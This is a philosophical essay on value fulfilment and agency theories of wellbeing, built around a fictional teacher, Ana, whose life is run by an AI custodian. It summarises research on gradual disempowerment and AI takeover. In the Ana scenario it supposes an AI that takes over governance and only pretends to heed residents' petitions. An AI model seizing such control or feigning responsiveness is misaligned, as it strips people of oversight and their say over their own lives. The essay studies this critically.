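# Value fulfilment and agency theories of wellbeing, and what they say of a life that is well provided for but powerless

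## The question: can a comfortable life without control be a good one for the person living it?

Wellbeing, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in, and the best-known answers are pleasure, getting what one wants, and having certain goods such as knowledge and friendship. More recent value fulfilment theories hold that a person's life goes well when she succeeds by the standards of her own values. Agency theories, also more recent, hold that it goes well when she functions well as an agent, which means roughly that she has coherent values, pursues them and realises them. These theories can differ sharply from the older ones about a person who is safe, healthy and comfortable because someone else provides for her, but who has no power over the arrangement. Patients in long-term care, dependent spouses and the subjects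 of benevolent rulers have lived in something like this position. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now discuss whether most people could end up in it, with AI systems as the providers.

### Powerless provision

Powerless provision is a life in which somebody reliably supplies a person's needs and comforts, but she has no effective say over the terms and could not change or leave the arrangement. The custodian is whoever provides for her and holds the control. The provision must be reliable to exclude cases such as a prisoner on starvation rations, who is also powerless but whose life is clearly bad without appeal to a theory of wellbeing.

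A person can depend on others without living a life of powerless provision. A patient who leaves her treatment to a surgeon, for example, can usually take the decision back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end or permanently derail civilisation, makes a similar distinction for humanity as a whole. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change objectives, rules and authority. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. The condition for powerless provision is weaker because it concerns one person's life. It requires only that she can never regain control herself, even if her grandchildren might.

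Such a person may lack three different things, and she can lack any one of them without the others.

One kind of control is a person's control over her own days, such as what she works at, whom she sees and how she spends an evening. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, hold that someone has control if she can choose aims that are realistic but would not come about anyway, and can be relied on to fulfil them. So if dinner arrives at seven whatever a person does, eating at seven is no evidence that she controls anything. Control in their sense also comes at different levels, so someone may decide what to do this afternoon but have no influence over where she lives.

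Another kind of control is a share in setting common rules. A foreign resident of a well-run city may arrange her life as she likes and still have no vote on the laws she lives under. A conscript in a democracy may have a vote but little say over his daily life.

The remaining one is security against the custodian changing the terms. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that if people were lucky, the computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that depending on such luck is part of the problem. Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit's republican political philosophy, which defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily interfere in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of the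 people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. Because the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, a pet that is free to roam the house is still dominated by its owner, however kind the owner is.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a benevolent dictator, because people stay free under a greater power only if they can contest and check its decisions. A guarantee that the AI would never want to turn on people would not be enough to make them free, since it still could if it wanted to. The exception would be an AI designed so that it could not want to, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose that limit on a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people in nearly every domain.

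This argument is about freedom and does not settle the question of wellbeing. If the custodian never uses its power and the person never worries about it, her experiences need not differ from those of someone fully secure. Sparrow does expect people in that position to worry, curry favour and find planning difficult, and on almost any theory of wellbeing these effects make the life worse. The theories differ on whether the insecurity is bad for her when the effects are absent.

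### The outcome in writing on AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest description of a prosperous and powerless humanity. Their scenario does not require an AI system to seize power. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well largely because they could not run without people. Firms needed workers and customers, and states needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People also had some deliberate influence through voting and consumer choice. As AI systems take over the work, both kinds of influence weaken, and firms and governments that resist the change lose ground to those that do not.

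Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs in an apparently rich economy. In the relative form, they keep considerable wealth through capital ownership, redistribution or a basic income. But labour's share of national income drifts towards zero, and people have less and less say in what the economy does. The state may look efficient and even benevolent, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Citizens may still vote, but their votes no longer affect the important decisions.

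Relative disempowerment is the closer match to a life that is well provided for but powerless. Yet the comparison that fits best, with cattle "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence", comes from the paper's account of absolute disempowerment. Much of the authors' worry is that the provision would not last, because institutions that no longer need people have little incentive to look after them. They also hold that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell, since humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. That is a judgement about humanity's prospects, and a person could accept it and still wonder whether her own life would be any worse for her.

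Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, considers the more abrupt case in which AI systems seize power, and distinguishes three possible meanings of "disempowerment". Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a flourishing day-to-day life, including the ability to get food and shelter and to form social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

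These correspond fairly well, though not exactly, to security, control over one's days and a share in the common rules. A person in custody has food and shelter but no power to obtain them, so she is incapacitated in one way but not deprived. Disenfranchisement applies to humanity as a whole, so if a single human dictator ruled the world, humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, although nearly everyone would have lost their say. Bales also describes a future in which people keep a flourishing society on Earth while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity then has no part in the broadest course of events, but a woman living in that society might run her own life and vote on its laws, so hers would not be a comfortable life without control.

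Bales thinks the case for expecting the most radical forms of disempowerment is speculative, and mostly sets aside the question of how bad each form would be. Research on that question has begun. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) look to financially dependent spouses, among other groups, for evidence on how people might fare if they relied on centralised AI production.

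### Good for a person, and good in itself

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry defines well-being as what is non-instrumentally good *for* a person, and distinguishes this from moral and aesthetic value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is good, but not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good whether or not it improves the giver's own life. Likewise, showing that it is unjust or undignified to provide for people while leaving them powerless does not by itself show that such a life is bad for them.

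Something is good as a means when it leads to other goods, as money does, and good in itself when it would be worth having without them. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2016) describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going there to ski. She cancels the trip, so the snow does her no good when it falls. People can also want control only as a means. Suppose a citizen wants a vote only so that the buses will run on time. If she loses the vote but the custodian runs the buses on time, she has lost nothing that she wanted for its own sake. But if she also wanted to be one of the people who decide about the buses, she has lost something however well they run.

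It is often hard to tell whether people want something for its own sake or as a means to something else. Heathwood mentions a father who hopes to see top marks on his son's report card. Seeing them seems good for the father, even though he may want them only as a means. People probably want a say in public affairs for similarly mixed reasons.

This distinction explains why the case has to assume reliable provision. In ordinary life, the best reason to want control is that people without it tend to be treated badly. That is a large part of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and it is a good argument that hedonists can accept too. Once people are certain to receive food, medicine and kindness, most of that reason no longer applies. The remaining question is whether control, or something closely connected to it, is good for a person in itself.

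### The main theories of wellbeing

Hedonism is the theory that wellbeing consists only in the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, held that the value of an experience depended on its intensity and duration. For a hedonist, powerlessness harms a person only to the extent that it feels bad or leads to things that feel bad. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experience she liked, such as that of writing a great novel, while she lay plugged in and wrote nothing. Many people would refuse to plug in, and conclude that wellbeing involves more than experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against dismissing hedonism so quickly. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure when they care about activities for their own sake, so reluctance to plug in may be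 a useful habit of mind rather than a guide to what is good. A person living under a custodian may, like the machine's user, do little of what she would once have done, but her surroundings are real and nobody need deceive her about them.

Desire satisfaction theories hold that getting what she wants is good for a person, and that stronger desires count for more. In the standard versions, a desire is satisfied when the thing wanted comes about, whether or not she knows of it or feels anything. The would-be novelist on the machine therefore does not get what she wants. Because some desires rest on ignorance, some versions consider what she would want if she knew and vividly appreciated the facts.

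Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people, and not merely because they bring pleasure or satisfy desires. Friendship and knowledge are the usual examples, and some lists include autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. Including autonomy is the most direct way to conclude that a comfortable but powerless life lacks something. However, it also invites the alienation objection, which is that the theory calls something good for a person even if she doesn't care about it.

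In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton stated the idea behind this objection, that what is good for someone must have some connection with what she would find compelling or attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. He called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* illustrates the idea with a woman whose job is tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative and whose religion only shames her. Work, family and faith appear on many people's lists of good things, but it would be absurd to tell her that hers are good for her.

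Philosophers disagree about how far the objection reaches. On a strict reading, called the resonance constraint, nothing is good for a person unless she values that very thing. Fanciullo thinks this is too strong, because health is good for infants and dogs even though they presumably cannot value anything in the required sense. The strict reading also implies that someone who spent her life enjoying herself without ever valuing enjoyment would be no better off than someone who stared at a wall without emotion. Fanciullo instead proposes the engagement constraint, which says that something is good for a person only if having it involves some positive feeling in connection with it. Friendship can then benefit someone who does not value it, provided it has brought her some joy or affection.

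The weaker constraint leaves more room for a list of goods that includes autonomy. A defender of such a list could say that running her own life is good for a woman who doesn't value autonomy but takes some pleasure in making her own decisions. If she were indifferent to both, the defender would have little to say, short of accepting that the theory is élitist and insisting that it is still true.

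Subjectivism is the view that what is good for a person depends on her own attitudes, such as wanting, enjoying or valuing. It overlaps with the other families of theory. Desire satisfaction is its standard form, but Heathwood also counts some versions of hedonism, along with theories based on achieving one's aims or realising one's values. Value fulfilment theories are therefore subjectivist, but they base wellbeing on valuing rather than wanting. To value something is, roughly, to have a settled pattern of wanting it, caring about it and treating it as a reason. Such theories can readily answer the alienation objection because they start from what already matters to the person. However, when her attitudes change, what is good for her may change too.

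### Ana

Ana is a fictional 45-year-old teacher. She values her relationship with her daughter, playing the cello, her health, teaching, and having a say in how her town is run.

Then an AI system becomes her custodian. It keeps her healthy and comfortable, provides company and fine instruments, makes her teaching unnecessary, and takes over the running of the town. Suppose it does all this competently and without cruelty, and Ana's days are at least as pleasant as they were. She can still play the cello and see her daughter. But she cannot vote the custodian out, bargain with it or move somewhere it does not govern, and if it decided to take the cello away, she could do nothing about it.

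So Ana has certainly lost her security and her say in the common rules. How much control she keeps over her own days depends on the custodian, who might leave her afternoons alone or plan every hour.

It is also unclear whether her values are still fulfilled. She valued health, and she has it, although she now does nothing to bring it about. If she valued teaching because she wanted the town's children to learn, the custodian may have given her all of that, but if she wanted to teach them herself, she has lost what she valued. She also wanted a say in running the town, and she does not have one, even though the town may be better run than ever.

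One question is how well Ana's life under custody goes by her current values. Her life usually counts as worse under value fulfilment and agency theories than under hedonism. The reasons for this difference, its size, and the circumstances in which it disappears all matter.

The other question is what follows if her values change. After ten years, Ana may no longer miss the classroom or care who runs the town, and may want only what the custodian provides. Her life might be going very well by those values. But she would have formed them in a place where holding on to the old ones could only bring disappointment, so success by them may not count for as much. Even if it does, the Ana who wanted a say in her town might have lost something that the later Ana is unable to miss.

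## What it is to value something and to fulfil a value

Whether Ana's life under custody goes well by her own values depends on what it takes to value something and what counts as fulfilling a value. Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, answers both questions briefly in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help* and at length in her 2018 book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*. On her theory, fulfilling a person's values makes her life go well if the values suit her emotions, if she can fulfil them together, and if she sees them as making her life go well.

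Tiberius is trying to avoid two opposite problems. Theories that start from what people actually want have trouble with someone who wants only money and power, or a person with anorexia nervosa who wants above all to be thin, because getting what they want does not seem worth aiming at. Theories that start from human nature or a list of objective goods face the alienation objection. A common compromise is to count only informed desires, but some philosophers have objected that the ideal of full information is itself alienating or even incoherent. Tiberius's ideal is instead based on how well a person could do, over the long term, by the standards of what that person cares about, and it allows that some of the person's present values may stand in the way.

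### Valuing and wanting

According to Tiberius, to value something is to have a coordinated pattern of emotions and motivations towards it and to take it as relevant to how one's life is going. A woman who values being a parent makes plans that include her child, enjoys their time together and is disappointed to miss a ballet recital. When she considers how her life is going, she considers how she is doing as a parent. Desires also motivate people, but values are more stable, are more deeply rooted in emotion, and play a special part in how people plan and assess their lives.

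Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, adds that the person must identify with the attitude. She must be disposed to see it as part of who she is and wants to be, and to treat it as justifying what she does. An urge to knock down icicles or a compulsion to wash one's hands fails this test, although many desire theories imply that satisfying either can benefit a person as much as realising what she cares about most. Raibley also holds that a person does not really value a thing if she is ignorant of its true nature. Suppose Ana treasured a companion that the custodian provided, but only because she believed it was fond of her. If it felt nothing, on this view she would not really value it.

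Values also differ from opinions. Bernard Reginster, reviewing Tiberius's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that if someone judges a thing valuable but hardly wants to pursue it and feels little regret when it fails, we may wonder how much she values it at all. Suppose Ana goes to council meetings, plans her week around them and gets angry when councillors ignore the residents. Her neighbour agrees that self-government is important but has not voted in years. When the custodian takes over the town, Ana fails at something she values, while her neighbour may lose only something he approves of. Asking people whether self-government matters would therefore be a poor way to find out how much its loss would harm them.

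### Meeting the standards of a value

Tiberius defines value fulfilment as succeeding by the standards that come with one's values, while continuing to think that those standards matter to how well one's life goes. Depending on the value, success may mean achieving a goal, keeping up a relationship or observing a principle. Some values, such as loyalty, mainly require the right attitude or character.

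Someone can wrongly believe that she has met a standard. Theunissen (2023), in *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being*, makes a related point against Richard Kraut, who holds that only conscious experience is good for a person in itself. Some activities, such as writing a novel or easing a patient's symptoms, have a goal beyond the activity, and their success can depend on how they affect other people. Even someone listening to music can feel absorbed and believe she is following how the parts fit together when she has misunderstood the piece.

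A custodian could therefore keep Ana happy without fulfilling her values. Suppose it notices that she misses teaching and sends her children who already know the material and pretend to struggle with it. She enjoys her afternoons, and a hedonist would count all of that enjoyment toward her wellbeing. On Tiberius's theory, she is failing at teaching, even though she will never find out.

The other half of the definition requires the person to keep holding the value. If Ana won a seat on the council ten years after she stopped caring about the town, her success would not fulfil any value of hers. Tiberius counts continuing warmth towards what one values as part of fulfilment, so people need fairly stable values to succeed by them. She accepts that values can also be too stable, and that it is hard to say in general when somebody should change theirs.

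A person's standards for fulfilling a value can change while the value stays the same. In the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Ask a Professor*, Tiberius gives the example of a person who values music and thinks this means playing at a high level. If she can no longer play that well, she might do better to shift her standards, perhaps towards appreciating other people's performances. Tiberius thinks this is often more realistic than giving up a basic value. How far standards can shift is less clear. Ana might come to think she has a say in the town because the custodian reads her letters, but at some point a person who keeps lowering the standard no longer holds the value she started with.

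### Appropriate values

Some things a person values are not good for her to pursue. Tiberius calls a value appropriate if it suits the person's desires and emotions, she endorses it on reflection, and she can fulfil it together with her other values over time. A man who became a lawyer because he admires the law, but who dreads every working day, has a value that does not suit his emotions. A gambler may love gambling but not endorse it, because on reflection he thinks it is a waste of his life.

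Tiberius uses the example of Joe, a gay evangelical Christian whose church rejects his sexuality, to illustrate the difficulty of fulfilling values together. If he also values a satisfying romantic relationship, his values are in serious conflict. A friend might urge him to join another church, but that could be bad advice if Joe cannot stop believing that he would be damned, or doesn't care much about romance. The conflict is starker in anorexia, because pursuing thinness threatens health and even life, without which the person cannot fulfil any of their values.

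Later work has tied these conditions more closely to psychology. In *Books & Papers*, Tiberius summarises a 2022 theory she developed with Colin DeYoung, in which wellbeing is the effective pursuit of values that do not conflict and that suit a person emotionally, motivationally and cognitively. *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius' value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing* (Fabian, 2022) uses psychological research about the self to explain how people identify and refine such values.

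All of these tests start from the person's own psychology, so Tiberius hopes to use them to criticise people's values without inviting the alienation objection. Jane, another of her examples, values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels, but she has no talent for it. A friend who helped her move towards an art she was better at would be helping her achieve what she already cares about.

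However, Tiberius also says in the alumni interview that appropriate values are ones that people can fulfil in their circumstances. Under custody, Ana cannot have an effective say in how her town is run. It seems to follow that wanting one is no longer appropriate, and perhaps that failing to get it matters less. That would be strange, since the custodian could then reduce the harm of taking away her vote by making sure she never got it back.

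Tiberius can avoid this conclusion because she asks anyone who wants to help a person to consider changing that person's situation as well as her values. Ana cannot change the custodian's hold on the town, so she may have good reason to care less about it. But the custodian can change it, and so should not treat her powerlessness as a fixed fact to which her values must adjust. Even if giving up a value is now the best thing Ana can do, she may still be worse off than if she had never needed to.

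### Comparing whole lives

Tiberius assesses a person's values together rather than one at a time. In one of her examples, Bob cares most about meaningful work and family life, which compete for his time. Since both matter to him, he may get more fulfilment in total from moderate success at each than from great success at one. He would also be unlikely to achieve great success by giving up one for the other. Working all the time brings diminishing returns, and it would probably damage his health and his enjoyment of life, which he also values.

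A custodian that made Bob's job unnecessary would end the conflict and let him give all his time to his family. On this theory, that might not improve his life, because it would leave him in much the same position as if he had abandoned his work. But a man who valued his job only for the salary might gain a good deal.

Values are also connected to one another, and some are more central than others. Someone may value running marathons as a means to health, or playing the piano as her way of valuing music. If Ana sees her friends at council meetings, losing her say in the town may also damage her friendships, while the extra hours might improve her cello playing. A fair comparison has to include both effects.

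Tiberius concludes that such comparisons leave each person with a set of roughly equally good lives rather than one best life. There are many ways to combine friendship, work and enjoyment, and she thinks the differences between them are too coarse to rank every life precisely. A young woman might do equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker. After twenty years as a lawyer she has fewer such options, because what she has learned and come to care about makes some lives more fulfilling than others. Matthews (2019), in *Values as Stars to Steer By*, quotes Tiberius's question about how anyone can make things better without knowing exactly where they are going. She answers that people can look for changes that bring them closer to some life in the set.

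So a life under custody is worse for Ana if every life still open to her is less fulfilling than those she could otherwise have had, not merely because it differs from her old one. At 45, after years of building her life around her pupils and her town, she may have fewer good alternatives than a 20-year-old would.

Tiberius also intends the theory as a guide for people who want to help others, so the custodian can use it. A helper should find out what the person's core values are, how well she is fulfilling them, and whether her present course will lead to a fulfilling life. A helper who is unsure can fairly safely assume that the person wants what nearly everybody wants, such as health, pleasure, friendship, close family ties, comfort and security. A cautious custodian who followed this advice could end up providing most of what Ana's custodian provides.

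Tiberius is much more wary of helpers who set a person's values aside for her own good. They may do so only if the values are truly harmful, the person could change, the relationship is suitable in respects such as trust and how well they know each other, and the helper is in a good position to judge all this. These conditions become stricter as the help becomes more intrusive. Tiberius's examples of when overriding might be necessary include drug addiction and membership of a dangerous cult, and wanting a say in local affairs is not much like either. A custodian that ignored Ana's wish for a say would need some justification other than her wellbeing.

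### The 2026 chapter by Raibley and Tiberius

Raibley and Tiberius present a joint version of the theory in "Value Fulfillment and the Prudential Good", a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*. They hold that the most essential part of wellbeing is having personal values and realising them through one's own agency, according to the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'* (2026).

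They also hold that it is "directly good" for a person to prize things without inner conflict, so that her motivations, judgments and feelings agree. In her 2018 book, Tiberius treated this kind of harmony partly as an aid to success, since people meet their aims better when they are not divided. If harmony is directly good, Ana benefits from loving the cello wholeheartedly, however well she plays. Being in custody need not change that. But if she kept teaching and came to think her lessons pointless, her judgment would conflict with her feelings, and she would lose some of this good even though she still had a class.

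The reference to a person's own agency makes the theory more demanding. It may impose an own-activity condition, meaning that a value benefits a person only if she helps to realise it. If so, the health that a custodian maintains for Ana would be useful to her but would not count as a value she had fulfilled.

Raibley illustrates the importance of agency with money, which a person can gamble away in a casino, spend on a status symbol or use for a holiday with her family. He argues that these are not equally good for her, although hedonism and preference theories allow them to be. He then lists activities that psychologists have found rewarding in themselves, including gardening, sport, art, learning, playing an instrument, volunteering and building family relationships. He says that a life with enough time for such things is about as good as one can hope for. Ana could do nearly all of them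 under a custodian that left her days free. Raibley and Tiberius can therefore emphasise agency without having to judge her life poor, at least if she cares mostly about such activities.

### The grass-counter and the depressed person

Philosophers often test subjectivist theories on a person who happily spends most of her time counting blades of grass and values nothing more highly. Reginster finds it hard to believe that such a life could go well for her. Tiberius can explain much of this doubt before she has to disagree with it. The grass-counter may be neglecting her health, or may have feelings and wants that counting doesn't satisfy. Almost any real person who lived like this would have values that were inappropriate by her own standards.

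But one can imagine a grass-counter who has no such conflicts, and Tiberius concedes that her life could go well for her. She makes a similar concession about the happy slave, whose case also raises the question of how oppression shaped his values. In a later talk, ANU's *Happy Immoralists and Satisfied Loners*, Tiberius suggests that people disagree about contented but friendless lives because they approach wellbeing with different practical interests. People may disagree about the grass-counter for the same reason. A parent has good reason not to raise a child to count grass, while a friend of a contented adult grass-counter may have good reason to leave her to it. This explains why both reactions are sensible, although it will not satisfy someone who thinks the grass-counter's life is simply bad for her. Tiberius therefore cannot object to a comfortable life under custody just because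 it is trivial, and has to base any objection on something that the person living it values.

Reginster raises a further problem about an ascetic who lives strictly by his principles and controls his contrary feelings. If emotional harmony matters only because it helps people fulfil their values, the ascetic's life seems to go well, since he fulfils his values without it. Some would find that hard to accept of a man in such inner conflict. The 2026 chapter gives Raibley and Tiberius a better answer. If wholehearted valuing is directly good, the ascetic lacks that good however well he keeps to his principles.

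A depressed person who values nothing has no values to fulfil or frustrate, so it is unclear why the theory should count her life as bad rather than neutral. Tiberius says that her life goes badly. Reginster replies that this judgment seems to depend on facts outside her own point of view, and suggests that people may have a basic emotional need to care about something, which in her case is unmet.

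Tiberius and DeYoung (2022), in *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being*, explain the badness of pain and nausea by people's aversion to them, and argue that a theory informed by psychology can also account for the most serious depression. Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, defends desire theory against a parallel objection by arguing that the problem arises only when a depressed person has no feelings at all, which makes it less forceful. Tiberius has also explored a hybrid theory in *Well-being, value fulfillment, and valuing capacities* (2023). If being able to value things were good for people whatever they valued, the depressed person would be missing something important. The 2026 chapter supports a similar conclusion, since the depressed person prizes nothing. But someone in a dreamless sleep also misses good things without being badly off, and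 severe depression seems much worse than that.

This matters for custody because some people who have everything done for them might gradually come to care about very little. If wellbeing depended only on the balance of fulfilment and frustration, their indifference would protect them from frustration, and their lives might look no worse than neutral.

Reginster's remaining objection concerns self-sacrifice. Tiberius describes Dahlia, who gives all her time and resources to fighting climate change at the expense of everything else she values. She seems to sacrifice her own good, but if her good depends on her priorities, and this is her priority, it is hard to see what she sacrifices. Tiberius answers that Dahlia gives up long-term fulfilment for what she values most at the moment. Reginster doubts this answer because Dahlia might be unable to live with herself if she did anything else, in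 which case her devotion might give her the most fulfilling life available.

A version of this problem affects Ana. If she went to council meetings purely out of duty, losing her say might be bad for the town or unjust to her without making her life worse. Tiberius can count only the values that a person sees as making her life go well. Public life would then contribute to Ana's wellbeing if she thought of it as part of living well, but not if she regarded it as a burdensome duty.

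### Which of Ana's values can a custodian fulfil?

Health is the easiest of Ana's five values for a custodian to fulfil for her. If she wants to be free of illness and pain, a good medical system can give her that without her doing anything. Only a strict requirement that she fulfil her values through her own activity would stop this from counting as fulfilment.

Ana's relationship with her daughter, her cello playing and her teaching all require her to take part. The custodian can give her a fine instrument and free afternoons, but it cannot play for her. It can also make it harder for her to take part without forbidding anything. Part of her relationship with her daughter may have been lending her money, giving her advice and looking after her when she was ill. If the custodian now does all this, mother and daughter can still enjoy each other's company, but they have less to do for each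 other.

Teaching is harder still, because Ana needs pupils who have something to learn from her. The custodian could leave some lessons to human teachers, but Ana might not want that if the children would learn less from her than from the custodian. Before the custodian came, she made sure the children learned by teaching them herself. Now she may have to choose between teaching them herself and letting them learn more from the custodian.

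Ana's wish for a say in the town is a wish for control, so good government by somebody else does nothing to fulfil it. If the custodian set up a residents' council and followed its advice about parks and bus routes, Ana would have some real influence, but none over the terms on which the custodian provides for everybody. If the custodian only pretended to listen, she would have no say, whether or not she noticed. If she also wants her town to be free of domination in Sparrow's sense, the custodian would have to give up its power, even if it always obeyed the residents' votes.

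Other people might describe their values in the same words as Ana and mean something different. The table gives three versions of each value.

| Value | A custodian can fulfil it for her | She has to take part | It consists in having control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Being free of illness and pain | Keeping fit by her own efforts | Deciding on her own treatment |
| Her daughter | Her daughter being safe and happy | Helping and confiding in each other | Settling between themselves where and how they live |
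| Music | Hearing beautiful music | Playing the cello well | Choosing what to play, when and for whom |
| Teaching | The town's children learning | Teaching them herself | Deciding what they should learn |
| The town | The town running well | Doing useful work for it | Having an effective say in how it is run |

Most people probably hold several versions of a value at once and have never needed to tell them apart. Their feelings are some evidence of which ones they hold. If Ana heard that the children were learning more from the custodian than they had from her, she might be simply delighted, which would suggest that their learning was what she had valued. If she were pleased for them but also sad, she had probably wanted to be the one who taught them.

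## Realising values by one's own action, and being reliably able to

Raibley holds that realising a value benefits someone directly only if she helps to bring it about. Ana's own part therefore matters whether she wants the town's children to learn or wants to teach them herself. A custodian that does everything for people leaves them fewer ways to benefit than they would have if the things they value only had to come about. Raibley's 2013 paper begins with a theory built on this condition and ends with a broader one, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she functions well as an agent.

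### The own-activity condition

On the first theory, it is intrinsically good for a person to realise one of her current values, knowingly and through her own activity, and intrinsically bad for her to fail at one. The more the value matters to her at the time, the greater the good or harm. People realise some values by achieving goals, and others by playing a sport they enjoy, looking after a friendship or keeping to a principle. Thinking also counts as activity. Raibley noted in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values* (2010) that someone who works out a scenario for a novel is doing something, even if she hardly moves.

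The condition deals with a problem for desire theories that the philosopher Derek Parfit raised. A traveller talks to a stranger on a train, learns that the stranger is ill and wants him to recover. The stranger does recover, but the traveller never hears about it. On simple desire theories, the recovery still improves the traveller's life. One remedy is to require that people know they have got what they wanted. Raibley thinks that even if the traveller heard the news, the recovery would not benefit him directly, because his desire never led him to do anything.

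Raibley's other case answers the objection that his theory makes every value self-serving. A man in the United States wants the clear-cutting of the Brazilian rainforest to stop, and identifies with that wish. The clearing stops and he finds out, but he gets no cleaner air or other side benefit. It would be odd if this improved his life. Raibley replies that the man never did anything about the forest, and perhaps believed there was nothing he could do. Protecting it is therefore not one of his values in the relevant sense, because it does not guide what he decides and does. Even if it were one of his values, he did not realise it, because he played no part in stopping the clearing.

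Suppose instead that the man raises money for charities that help to end the clearing. Raibley accepts that the man then benefits, because he made some causal contribution to saving the forest, even if others did too. The benefit depends on how much he cares, and Raibley adds that the theory could also take account of how much he did. Benefiting does not make the man selfish, since he did not take up the cause for his own welfare.

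These details affect what a custodian can do for Ana. If it prevents disease by treating the water supply, she contributes nothing to her health. If it recommends exercises and she does them every morning, she contributes a lot. If it lets her press the button that starts her treatment, she contributes something, but on the amended theory her contribution would be worth very little to her.

The condition is harder to accept when the outcome concerns someone close. Suppose Ana's daughter falls ill and the custodian cures her while Ana can only wait. Ana has surely gained more than the traveller on the train. Raibley could answer that the cure is good for Ana as a means, because it lets her go on being a mother to her daughter, which she will do by her own activity for years to come. That explains most of the benefit, but some people will think the recovery was already good for Ana on the day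 it happened.

### Aims and windfalls

Other philosophers reach a similar condition by thinking about goals. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, describes a group of views on which achieving a goal can be good for a person apart from any good in the thing achieved or in the process of getting it. On these views, a person has a goal only if she intends to bring something about by her own efforts, and she achieves it only if those efforts are part of the reason it comes about. Portmore imagines someone who starts a company to get rich. The company goes bankrupt, but then a rich uncle dies and leaves the founder millions. The founder has not achieved the goal, because the money came from a windfall.

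Much of what a custodian provides is a windfall in this sense. Most philosophers in this group think that other things, such as pleasure, are good for people too, so they can accept that windfalls have some value. But they would say that Ana misses something when the custodian hands her what she was working towards.

Simon Keller and T. M. Scanlon, two leading members of the group, disagree about which goals count. According to Portmore, Scanlon counts only rational goals, while Keller counts any goal, whether or not it is worth achieving. Keller, unlike Scanlon, must therefore accept that the grass-counter gains something from reaching her daily total. Raibley agrees with Keller that the benefit does not depend on whether the aim is objectively worthwhile. Unlike both, however, he treats aims as only one kind of value, so someone under custody who has no goals left to achieve could still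 realise values by visiting her friends or playing music she already knows well.

Keller also holds that an achievement is worth more to a person the more productive effort she puts into it. This suggests that a custodian could improve residents' lives by making simple things laborious, such as by switching off the lifts so that they had to climb ten floors to dinner. Portmore argues that what matters is how much a person has sacrificed for a goal, and that it is good for her when success redeems the sacrifice. Suppose Ana gave up her evenings for three years to campaign for a library, and the custodian then built one in a week, without regard to the campaign. The town would have its library, but Ana's sacrifice would have achieved nothing. On Portmore's view, she loses more than a neighbour who had only signed the petition. If so, a custodian's takeover most harms the people who had given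 up most for public life.

### Can powerlessness remove a value?

If, as in the rainforest case, a wish that never guides action is not a value, then a person who becomes completely powerless over something may stop valuing it in Raibley's sense. She can then no longer fail to realise that value, so the theory may imply only that she lacks it, although most people would think she had been harmed.

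One custodian invites residents to send petitions and ignores nearly all of them. Ana keeps writing and keeps failing. Another custodian announces that it will never take any notice of what residents want, and everybody believes it. After a year or two, Ana no longer plans anything around the town's affairs. On a strict reading, she has stopped valuing a say in them and so is no longer frustrated. The first custodian, which left her some hope, has therefore frustrated her more than the second.

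Raibley's wording is a little looser than this. The man in his example does nothing about the forest, and Raibley says only that the man may believe nothing can be done. Keller's condition on goals is stricter. As Portmore explains it, nobody can have as a goal something she believes she cannot affect, so a person may want an immortal soul but cannot make having one her goal. In practice the two conditions will often give the same result, because people who are sure they can do nothing about something usually stop deliberating about it.

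One reply open to Raibley is that a value can guide what a person does even when she cannot bring about the thing she values. He describes a dissident who cares above all about democratic reform and protests in public, knowing that she will spend years in prison or under house arrest. Nothing suggests that she stops valuing reform once she is confined. Ana might similarly keep the old council's records safe, teach her daughter how it used to work and refuse to sit on a sham committee. Her value would still shape her life, and the custodian would still be frustrating it. But this depends on her determination, and she may eventually give up.

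Another reply is to describe values more broadly. A mother who can do nothing about her child's incurable illness clearly still values the child, who guides most of what she does. In *Happiness is not Well-Being*, Raibley (2011) says that people are directly harmed when their values are impeded or destroyed, and not only when they fail to reach a goal. If Ana still does things for the town, losing her say damages a value she has kept. The reply is weaker for someone whose only involvement in public life was voting and going to meetings.

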